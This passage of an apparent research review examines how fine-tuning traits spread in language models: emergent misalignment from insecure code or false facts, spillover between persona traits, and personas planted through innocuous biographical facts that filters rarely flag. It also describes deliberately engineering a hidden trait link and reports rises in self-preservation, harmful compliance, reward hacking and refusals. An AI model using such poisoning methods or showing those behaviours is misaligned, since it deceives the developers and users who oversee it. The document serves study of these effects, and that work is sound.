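If $g$ is 3, 90% of the change carries over to topics that no example mentioned. If $g$ is 0.5, only 20% does. The broad route also needs a smaller change when $g$ is large. With $g = 3$, raising the score by 3 takes a change of 1 in $b$ or 3 in $w$. The data include no harmless answers on other topics, so the loss never penalises the broad change.

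Real networks are far more complicated, but research on their internals suggests that a general disposition to do harm is easy to strengthen. Wang and colleagues found their "toxic persona" feature using a dictionary built on pre-training text, and Nadaf's subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning began.

### Distance from the training data

The invented model treats all other topics alike. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that real models don't. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each prompt they measured how far the original model's activation $h$ lay from $\mu$, the average activation on the training prompts:

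$$d = 1 - \frac{h \cdot \mu}{\lVert h \rVert \lVert \mu \rVert}.$$

After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Since the distances come from the model before fine-tuning, a developer could use them to estimate in advance where a trait will spread most.

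The correlation looks stronger than it would for single prompts because the group averaged harmfulness scores over bins of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which removes much of the scatter. The group also reported the layer with the strongest result. For the three advice datasets, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer, but open-endedness doesn't explain the pattern for insecure code. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could change its average harmfulness by more than 50 points out of 100, and distance barely predicted which additions would do so.

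The form of the training examples also affects how much misalignment they cause. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned a similar judgement, and rewrote insecure code as conversational advice about programming. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. Because the test questions are conversational, some of the apparent spread between topics may come from a match in format. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once. When lengths were matched, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

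Li and colleagues take their results as evidence that fine-tuning does not install a general evil persona. When they used a system prompt to make the original models evil, harmfulness hardly depended on distance. The average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for models trained on insecure code. However, the correlation under the evil prompt varied widely between models, and in OLMo it was −0.66, about the same as with fine-tuning.

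An experiment that removed directions from a model's activations is more persuasive. In an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction from one trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. The two datasets must have changed OLMo in different ways, even though both made it harmful.

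### Training on answers the model knows to be false

Bad medical advice is harmful, and a capable model has usually also learned that it is false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues separated falsehood from harm by training on false but harmless answers. They had a model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. They sorted the answers into five levels based on GPT-4.1-mini's scores of how wrong each one was. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, a small Qwen model answered Madrid at the mildest level, and at the worst level it said the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

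Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on the mildest mathematical errors and over 60% of the time after training on the worst. In all four domains, the less the original model believed the trained answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. General knowledge scores mostly did not drop. The fine-tuned models wrote free-text answers as wrong as the ones they were trained on, but they still preferred the true answers in multiple-choice questions.

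Very wrong answers are less believable than mildly wrong ones, but they also suggest a speaker who is joking or doesn't care, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of disbelief. The team therefore ran another experiment that kept the falsehood the same. They chose 12 facts that the model firmly believed, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and made two datasets for the false version of each. For the "instructed" dataset, they told the model to assert the false claim in its answers and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive" dataset, they gave the model instructions that described a world in which the claim was true. They removed the instructions before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

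To see how much belief in the true fact survived, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations whether the model represents a statement as true:

$$B = \frac{m_{\text{true}} - m_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $m_{\text{true}}$ and $m_{\text{false}}$ are the probe's average scores for statements of the true and false versions, and $\sigma$ is the spread of its scores on unrelated prompts. A positive $B$ means the model still represents the true version as more true.

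All the models trained on instructed data asserted the false claim, but those that retained more belief in the truth were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on the questions from Betley and colleagues and 0.77 on a set from the UK's AI Security Institute. Most models trained on immersive data learned to represent the false claim as true, and they were less misaligned than the models trained on instructed data for at least 11 of the 12 facts.

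So it seems to matter whether the model knows that the answers are false, possibly because this affects whether it learns a narrow or a broad solution. If a model comes to believe that Britain stayed in the European Union, it can fit the data by changing its beliefs about one event. If it doesn't, training has to make the false answers likely in some other way, which could be by making the model more willing to say false things in general. In the four-domain experiment, dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism grew most along their persona vectors.

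The evidence is correlational. A simple word-count classifier can tell instructed answers from immersive ones 89% of the time, so some other feature of the wording could contribute to the misalignment. One fact, about Pluto, produced more misalignment than the surviving belief predicts. All the training used LoRA adapters, and other methods may implant beliefs more or less deeply.

Developers who update a model's knowledge can't easily spot the problem in false-fact data, because the data look innocent. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact dataset, compared with more than 75% in datasets of harmful advice. Developers also can't rely on checking that the updated model repeats the new fact, because the most misaligned models repeated it too.

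### Predicting spread from the in-domain rate

Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether the amount of spread follows a general rule. They fine-tuned five models: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture from the other four. For unsafe advice, they trained the models on medicine or extreme sports and also tested them on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. For sycophancy, they trained them on legal or medical questions and also tested them on finance, security and sport. They varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude, along with settings such as the amount of data and the adapter rank, so the models learned each trait to very different degrees.

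For each pair of topics, the in-domain and out-of-domain rates followed an approximately straight line after a change of scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

The probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, reverses the function in the invented model and turns a rate back into a score, so 84% becomes 1 and 50% becomes 0. It spreads out rates near 0% and 100%, where a change in score changes the rate less. The slope $\beta$ is the change in the out-of-domain score for each one-unit increase in the in-domain score, and $\alpha$ is the out-of-domain score when the in-domain rate is 50%. Rates of exactly 0 or 100% would give infinite scores, so the group calculated the rate for $k$ positive answers out of $n$ as $(k+0.5)/(n+1)$.

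Runs from all five models lay close to the same line. For the 14 main pairs of topics, the line accounted for about 90% or more of the variance in out-of-domain scores ($R^2 \geq 0.9$), and for medicine to home repairs, 97%.

The lines are less accurate for a model left out of the fit. When the group fitted each line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests for unsafe advice, $R^2$ was negative, meaning that always guessing the held-out model's own average would have worked better. The worst case was OLMo trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, where its rate of unsafe advice hardly varied. OLMo's slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. A line fitted to other models can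 therefore give a developer a rough estimate, but it needs checking on the model in question.

Unsafe advice is also a much broader category than the malice that Betley and colleagues measured. Of the same 547,156 answers, 25.4% were judged unsafe under the main instructions and 4.3% were judged misaligned under Betley and colleagues' criteria. The study mostly shows how bad advice spreads from one subject to another. In a check on the spread from medicine to home repairs, an approximately straight line also appeared under the stricter criteria.

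### Moving along the line and changing its slope

Mukherjee and colleagues found that training choices such as a lower learning rate or weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, mostly move a model along its line. A model trained with a lower learning rate gives less unsafe advice about home repairs because it also gives less unsafe advice about medicine. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the weight decay or using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning altered the line's slope by at most 0.13.

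The invented model has the same property. Combining its two scores gives

$$z_{\text{out}} = \text{constant} + \frac{g^2}{g^2+1}\,z_{\text{in}},$$

which is a probit line with the carried-over share as its slope. The learning rate and the length of training change $s$, which raises both scores in a fixed proportion. Weight decay shrinks $b$ and $w$ by the same factor. None of them changes $g$, so the slope stays where it was. Choosing which layers to train can change $g$, because it determines which internal features training is able to strengthen.

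Mukherjee and colleagues tested this choice by training only three consecutive layers at a time. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the earliest three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Suppose the intercept is zero and the in-domain rate is 84%, a score of 1. The out-of-domain scores are then 0.63 and 0.37, which correspond to rates of about 74% and 64%. Other starting rates give:

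| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, earliest layers (slope 0.63) | Out-of-domain rate, last layers (slope 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 26% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 84% | 74% | 64% |
| 98% | 90% | 77% |

The lines cross at 50%, and below that a shallower slope means the trait spreads more to other topics. Real lines also have intercepts. If both intercepts were −0.5, an in-domain rate of 84% would give rates of 55% and 45% on other topics. A trainer who wants to know which layers are safer therefore has to compare actual rates as well as slopes.

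The group compared pairs of runs whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points of each other. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers instead of the earliest lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 points. Where the in-domain rate was at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points, and training the last layers gave the lower out-of-domain rate in 94% of comparisons. Restricting training to the last layers therefore reduces the spread most when a model has learned the unsafe advice well. About three-quarters of the paired runs came from one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

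The reason depth matters is still unknown. Features that support broad transfer may be easier to alter in some layers than in others, but steering doesn't show the same pattern. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend from early to late layers. The invented model's slope never exceeds 1, so it can't explain the slope of 1.15 from medicine to extreme sports that resulted from training OLMo's earliest layers.

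Training only the last layers also does not keep a desired trait while dropping an undesired one, because it appears to limit how far useful learning carries over too. When the group trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training later layers again gave shallower slopes on other kinds of text and in other languages.

Sycophancy appeared about as often out of domain as in domain, whichever layers the group trained, and followed neither the 0.63 line nor the 0.37 line. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily, but there may be a more specific reason in the data. In their examples, a user gives a name and states a mistaken belief, about a legal letter in one case and an insulin dose in another, and the model agrees. If the test questions on finance or sport have the same form, the trigger for the trait is present in every domain, so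 changing the topic makes little difference.

### Spreading beneficial traits

If training can easily strengthen a general disposition to do harm, it may do the same for good dispositions. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated conversations that call for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains from medicine to games. They replaced 5% of a standard training mixture with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. For comparison, they trained a baseline model on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computing power.

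The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, safety, health and other topics. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

With 12 domains in the training data, some of these gains could come from overlap with the tests. To check this, the group trained another model using only health conversations for the 5%, and tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17 of them, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the test to get credit) rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for general misalignment rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be due to chance. A model trained without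 health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations, so the transfer worked in both directions.

The reward mattered more than the conversations. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with the original reward, but none did when the researchers kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. This resembles the educational control in the insecure-code experiment, where changing the context of similar code changed what spread.

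Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, but seven of those tested traits it had been trained on. On a test for scheming, the gain among these answers was only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the improvement there came mainly from refusals. The trained model also beat the baseline on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

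Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.31, almost as much as the 0.35 drop for a comparison model that had not been through this reinforcement learning. But the harm spread much less to other topics. The model's general misalignment score fell by 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning of this kind, with or without the beneficial traits, so the resistance may come from extensive reinforcement learning in general rather than from those traits.

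## How training one trait changes other traits

Fine-tuning can spread a trait to new topics, as when a model that learned to give bad medical advice also gives bad advice about home repairs. It can also change traits that the trainer never meant to change, which Hunter and colleagues call spillover. Spillover is harder to predict than the spread of one trait between topics, for which Mukherjee and colleagues could often fit a single line to five models.

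### Measuring spillover between 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues raised each of their 24 traits in turn and measured how the other 23 changed. The traits also include narcissism, risk affinity, care for animals and adherence to particular schools of ethics. To raise a trait, they described it in a system prompt, put eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 50 example answers, or ran reinforcement learning with the judge's score for the trait as the reward.

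The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (which has had no post-training), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They skipped two of the twelve combinations of method and model, which left 240 runs, one for each trait in each of the remaining ten. They dropped 24 of these runs because the target trait barely changed.

For each method and model, the results form a matrix with a row for each trained trait and a column for each measured trait. If method $E$ raises trait $A$ in model $M$, the spillover onto trait $B$ is

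$$S_{M,E}(A \to B) = z_B(M_{A,E}) - z_B(M),$$

where $M_{A,E}$ is the model afterwards and $z_B$ is its score for trait $B$. To compute that score, the group converted the judge's mark $s_p$ for each of $n$ test prompts, from 0 to 100, into log-odds and averaged them:

$$z_B = \frac{1}{\sigma_B} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \log\frac{q_p}{1-q_p}, \qquad q_p = \frac{s_p+0.5}{101}.$$

Like the probit, log-odds stretch the two ends of the scale. Dividing by $\sigma_B$, the spread of the log-odds across prompts and models, puts all traits in the same unit. If $\sigma_B$ were 1.5, for example, a spillover of 0.84 would raise a typical mark from 20 to about 47, or from 80 to about 93.

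On average, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the target, counting rises and falls alike. The median ratio was 0.27, and it was similar for every method and model. Runs that moved the target further also tended to move the other traits further. The average hides some large effects, including several in which a harmless trait raised a worrying one:

| Trait raised by fine-tuning | Trait that rose with it | Spillover, average of three models |
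|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Risk affinity | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based (deontological) ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Training for cooperation had the oddest results. The model complied with more harmful requests, but it also became more punitive, less agreeable and less caring towards the user. A general willingness to go along with people could explain the increased compliance, but it wouldn't easily explain the other changes.

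The group did each run only once, but every effect in the table was positive in all three models, so the effects are unlikely to be due to chance. Their sizes are less certain, because they are the largest effects among many pairs, and luck usually inflates the largest results somewhat. All three models also learned each trait from the same 50 answers, so a quirk in those answers would affect all three.

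Such quirks are hard to avoid. The group had a judge score every example answer on all the other traits, then removed or rewrote questions whose answers differed on more than one unintended trait. They still acknowledge that ordinary prose always carries small cues about many traits, so some of the measured spillover may come from the model learning directly from those cues.

### Links that run in one direction

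After supervised fine-tuning, the effect of training trait $B$ on trait $A$ was a poor predictor of the effect of training $A$ on $B$. The rank correlation between measured spillover and a forecast based on the reverse effect was 0.18, where 1 means the forecast ranks all the effects correctly and 0 means it is no help. For reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.56. A developer using supervised fine-tuning therefore can't reliably find the harmless traits that raise power-seeking by training one model to seek power and checking which other traits increased.

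Training for honesty and humility, which the study treats as one trait, lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Similarly, training for spite made models more power-seeking, but the reverse effect was small.

This asymmetry is evidence against a simple geometric explanation of spillover. If each trait had one direction in the activations and training moved the model along it, spillover would depend on the angle between the two directions, which is the same from $A$ to $B$ as from $B$ to $A$. Noise from single training runs would also make symmetric effects look less symmetric, but the reinforcement learning runs had the same noise.

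### Drift

Some of the change in a trait has nothing to do with which other trait the trainer chose. Hunter and colleagues call this component drift, and estimate it by averaging the spillover onto trait $B$ over the other trained traits:

$$D_A(B) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{A' \neq A,\,B} S(A' \to B).$$

Here $k$ is the number of traits in the sum. This average uses no information about $A$, but when used to predict how training $A$ will change $B$, it had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the measured spillover.

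The group also fine-tuned each model on three neutral datasets, which they built in the same way but without a target trait. For Qwen3.5-9B, both measures moved in the same direction on three of the traits that drifted:

| Trait | Drift over trait datasets | Change after neutral datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Care for the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

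Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its own base version. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the original difference between the base and post-trained models. One explanation is that almost any fine-tuning removes some of the character that post-training gave the model. This resembles an argument about insecure code, that fine-tuning returns a model to the original next-token predictor. However, the neutral datasets moved Qwen much less, so the trait datasets must share something else that causes drift. For instance, they might all reward strong opinions, which a post-trained assistant usually avoids.

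An earlier version of the experiment also found a shared component inside the model. The group fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately on 24 traits and recorded how its average activations shifted on neutral prompts. In all 276 pairs of traits, the two shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, and one common direction accounted for about half the length of each shift. Even after the group removed this common direction, traits with opposite behaviour did not have opposite shifts.

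A rise in $B$ after training $A$ therefore doesn't prove that the two traits are linked. Suppose that in a single model, cooperation training raises compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, while training on other traits raises it by 0.56 on average. Only the difference of 0.28 is specific to cooperation. An unchanged $B$ can also hide a link. If training usually lowers a model's measured care for the user, training on a trait that leaves this score unchanged may be counteracting that drop.

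Drift still matters to a developer, because a model that complies with more harmful requests is more dangerous whatever the reason. But it needs a different remedy, because dropping the cooperation data would remove only the part of the increase in compliance that is specific to cooperation, and the drift would return with whatever data replaced it.

### How well spillover can be forecast

The best forecast for one model came from fine-tuning other models on the same data:

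| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with spillover after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Drift | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best instructions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
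| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect | 0.18 |

To forecast from human traits, the group matched each trait to a construct in personality psychology and had Claude use known human correlations to predict how training one trait would change the others. For example, narcissistic people tend to be less honest and humble, so training for either narcissism or honesty and humility should lower the other. The forecast did somewhat better, at 0.41, for the pairs with the strongest human evidence. It predicted the effects of cooperation in the wrong direction and missed some very large effects, such as a fall of 2.2 in agreeableness after training for certainty.

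Claude made its other forecasts from the trait definitions, test questions and judge's instructions, without seeing any results. The researchers gave it theories to apply, including simplicity bias and the Persona Selection Model, but none produced clearly better forecasts than its own judgement.

A system prompt is the easiest useful test because it needs no training. It can help researchers choose which traits to check, but with a correlation of 0.58, it accounts for only about a third of the variation in rank, so it can't replace testing the trained model.

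The spillover has some structure. A factor analysis, which looks for traits that rise and fall together, found three clusters in all three models, accounting for about half the variance. The first contains narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk affinity, power-seeking and sycophancy. The second has agreeableness and care for users and animals at one end, and punitiveness and spitefulness at the other. The third contains honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. These clusters partly resemble human personality, which fits the Persona Selection Model, but that account doesn't explain why supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait had such different side effects.

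### Biographical facts that imply a character

Hunter and colleagues chose examples to display a trait. In other experiments the examples display nothing objectionable, but the model seems to infer from them who is speaking. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers about the speaker's life, such as a birthplace in Austria or a taste in music. Each answer was innocuous, but together they matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model gave Hitler's name when asked who it was, and expressed extreme views on questions that the training answers didn't cover.

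Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of these facts. The model identified as Hitler in 71% of its answers to questions about its identity after two passes through the data, and in 99% after five. The researchers also put the facts in the prompt of an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B. This model began to take on the identity after about six facts, and its average alignment score on 38 other questions fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. They consider the prompted version largely role-play, since the models often recognise that the prompt describes somebody.

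Whether adopting a persona makes a model misaligned depends on the person described. Kim, Berczi and Ududec gave 13 models facts about nine different figures, again without fine-tuning. Between three and ten facts were enough for a model to answer as the figure more than half the time. Harmless figures produced almost no misalignment, while harmful ones produced rates of up to 80%. The data had the same format in both cases, so the difference came from what the model already knew about the figure. A content filter that reads the facts one by one will find little that is objectionable, and filters flagged only 3% of these prompts, compared with 24 to 33% of prompts that asked for the figure directly.

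However, the fine-tuned model doesn't play Hitler consistently. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found that it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. They conclude that the training made the model bring up Hitler and Nazism in almost any context. Some of the apparent change of character may therefore be a simpler association between questions about identity and one name.

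Their method was to ask each model 175 clear questions 20 times and have a judge sort the answers into positions that one speaker couldn't sincerely hold together. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the effective number of positions is

$$e^H, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

A model whose answers all agree scores 1, and one whose answers split evenly between two contradictory positions scores 2. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06, while GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code scored about 2.4 (an average $H$ of 0.89). The insecure-code model had also become worse at school mathematics, but the Hitler model had not, so a loss of ability doesn't explain all the contradictions.

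Training a model to play a character may also change little of what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each of 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They then used a linear probe to score false statements on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Scores for outdated claims that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05, while scores for false claims about historical evils rose by 0.28 in an emergently misaligned version of the same model. When challenged, the role-playing models maintained their false claims 14% of the time, and the misaligned model 56%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different statements and the role-playing models had a system prompt naming the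 character.

### A politician's style without the politics

Style alone can also imply a speaker. In one experiment, a researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A political bias check rated nearly all of the rewritten text neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After fine-tuning on the rewritten excerpts, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the political compass test, a questionnaire that scores economic and social views. Mixing the rewritten text half and half with the original essay reduced the shift but did not remove it.

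The questionnaire is poorly suited to this purpose. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning usually shifted models' scores significantly whether or not the content was political. The effect still shrank when the data contained less of the style, which suggests that style contributed. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all the altered text, and Hunter and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's traits can move towards those of the model that wrote its training answers, so the effect may come from GPT-4o-mini's traits instead. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the same essay in a different style would separate the two explanations.

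### Economics answers and political views

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used better controls in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They had Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks for fine-tuning data. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each set of answers and had a judge score its answers on other subjects from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning).

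For each prompt $p$ the shift was

$$\Delta(p) = \bar{s}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(p) - \bar{s}_{\text{original}}(p),$$

where each $\bar{s}$ is an average over repeated answers. Across subjects outside economics, the right-leaning data moved the model by −0.186 and the left-leaning data by +0.168. Views on criminal justice and the environment moved, and so did answers about holidays and food. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

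The two datasets had the same questions and format, so subtracting one result from the other should cancel any drift common to both. The models ended up 0.354 apart, which is strong evidence that the slant of the answers caused the difference. The comparison is needed because training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Anyone who tested only the right-leaning model would have attributed that part of the shift to the slant of its answers.

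Prompting partly predicted the effects of fine-tuning. When the researchers put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, its answers on economics moved almost as far as they did after fine-tuning. The right-leaning examples in the prompt had little effect on its answers about other subjects. The fine-tuned models also took more extreme positions than the prompted ones. One defended claims about race that the original model rejected, and a left-leaning one argued that redistributing power usually requires violence or the threat of it.

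Data on more practical topics had similar effects. A set of 62 questions about business and finance, such as pricing and revenue forecasts, produced about three-quarters of the shift. Fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved the model to the left by 0.152. The effect was much smaller in Gemma-3 12B, at −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning economics.

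Graham and colleagues suspect that the models adopt particular personas suggested by details of the data, rather than simply becoming conservative or progressive, though they don't know the mechanism. In another of their datasets, answers written by an imaginary classical music snob moved the model to the right on transgender people and to the left on the environment. Part of the shift may also come from associations between words. Models trained on right-leaning economics more often chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" in questions about physical directions, and left-leaning models chose them less often, although economic views give no reason to prefer one direction over another.

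Incoherence might also explain the shifts, since *An Investigation of Model Coherence* found that the economics models contradicted themselves more than the model they were fine-tuned from. Mixing in ordinary assistant data restored their coherence. In the original economics study, about half of the left-leaning shift remained after training on an equal mixture, which suggests that this shift doesn't depend on incoherence. Most of the right-leaning shift disappeared.

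Training a model on a preference with political associations doesn't always shift its political views in the expected direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team from the American South and another to name one from a coastal state. Terry expected the first to become conservative and the second liberal. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but mostly in the same way. For example, both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, while the original model almost always gave 9, and both became more favourable to gun rights.

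The similarity suggests that both models drifted from the original model. As Terry points out, both datasets teach the model to state preferences, which the original usually avoids. The trained models were also less coherent. Each training example was only a question and a team name, so it gave much less evidence about the speaker than a paragraph of economic argument does.

### Creating a link on purpose

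None of these experiments shows whether the training examples contain hints of the second trait or the two traits were already linked in the model. In the second case, called trait entanglement, learning one trait makes the other more likely. In July 2026, a researcher tested whether such a link can be created deliberately, using a love of owls as the second trait because it has no natural connection to the first.

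In the first version, the aim was a model that would love owls if someone later trained it to write in capitals. The steps were:

1. Train a small adapter that makes the model write in capitals, then freeze it.
2. Collect about a thousand ordinary prompts with two answers each: the model's normal answer, and one it wrote under a system prompt telling it that it loves owls.
3. Train the model's own weights on the owl answers while the adapter is attached, and on the normal answers while it is detached, alternating between the two.
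4. Remove the adapter.

This reverses the usual use of LoRA. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $a$ for the frozen adapter, the training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_x \log p_{\theta+a}(y_x^{\text{owl}} \mid x) - \sum_x \log p_\theta(y_x^{\text{normal}} \mid x).$$

The first sum trains the model to express a love of owls when the adapter has put it in the internal state that goes with writing in capitals. The second keeps the model's behavior normal when no adapter is attached.

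The researcher then tried other ways to reach that state in Qwen2.5-3B, and asked the model for its favourite animal. A newly trained adapter strongly elicited owls, as did a steering vector, a few examples in capitals and an answer already begun in capitals, but a system prompt asking for capitals did not. The researcher suspects that a model following such an instruction keeps its default persona and writes in capitals only because someone asked.

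The next version used the larger Qwen2.5-7B and replaced capitals with emergent misalignment, using an adapter trained on risky financial advice. When the researcher later trained a fresh adapter on the financial data, the model chose owls 91.7% of the time on average. Fresh adapters trained on two other harmful datasets that were not used to create the link gave 64.2% and 74.2%, with more variation. The link therefore depended partly on something the harmful datasets have in common and partly on financial advice in particular.

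### Loosening the links behind emergent misalignment

The same approach can weaken a link that already exists. The researcher trained an adapter on bad medical advice, froze it, and trained the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to behave like the original model on prompts outside medicine, whether or not the adapter was attached. This used distillation, in which the original model acts as a teacher and the training reduces the difference between its token probabilities and the student's. While the adapter was attached, the weights had to learn to cancel its effects on other topics. After five rounds, each with a new adapter, fresh harmful training had these effects:

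| Harmful dataset | Misalignment on other topics, before and after | Harmful answers in-domain, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26% → 11% | 56% → 46% |
| Financial | 50.9% → 26% | 90.3% → 91.9% |
| Extreme sports | 21.5% → 8.9% | 89.5% → 90.8% |

The financial and sports results are the most informative. The models learned the narrow behaviour as well as before, but misalignment on other topics fell by about half or more, even though the loosening had used only medical adapters. By contrast, lowering the learning rate usually weakens both the misalignment and the narrow behaviour. Weaker learning may explain part of the medical result.

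The three datasets were the same before and after, so the difference must come from the model's weights. The owl case is clearer evidence of this, because no example of bad financial advice mentions owls. A link between two traits can therefore exist in the model, and a developer who inspects only the fine-tuning data could miss it.

The data still matter because they determine which state the model enters. Different harmful datasets triggered the owls at different rates. The experiment doesn't show how most natural links arise. When Hunter and colleagues found similar spillover in three models, the cause could have been links that all three had learned from similar pre-training text, or cues in the 50 answers they shared. Because the experiment used an artificial link, it shows only that the first explanation is possible.

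This is a small proof of concept on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, with one artificial trait and three closely related harmful datasets. Testing a fresh adapter trained on harmless financial advice would help check the 91.7% figure, because the model may have learned to respond partly to the topic of finance or to the presence of an adapter. The loosening was also incomplete. After five rounds, training on financial advice still produced misaligned answers on other topics about a quarter of the time.

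The method's side effects are unknown too. It teaches the model to stay as it was outside the training topic, so it could also stop useful traits from spreading. The test measured only misalignment. A trainer who wants French but not capitals to carry over to new topics would need to know how the method affects both.

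## How a trait spreads beyond the prompt it was trained under

A developer who wants a trait in only some conversations can train it under a particular system prompt and leave that prompt out elsewhere, but the trait can still appear without the prompt. OpenAI rewarded playful language when training one optional ChatGPT personality, and its models began to mention goblins to users who had never chosen that personality.

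### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Its system prompt told the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. The habit grew with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

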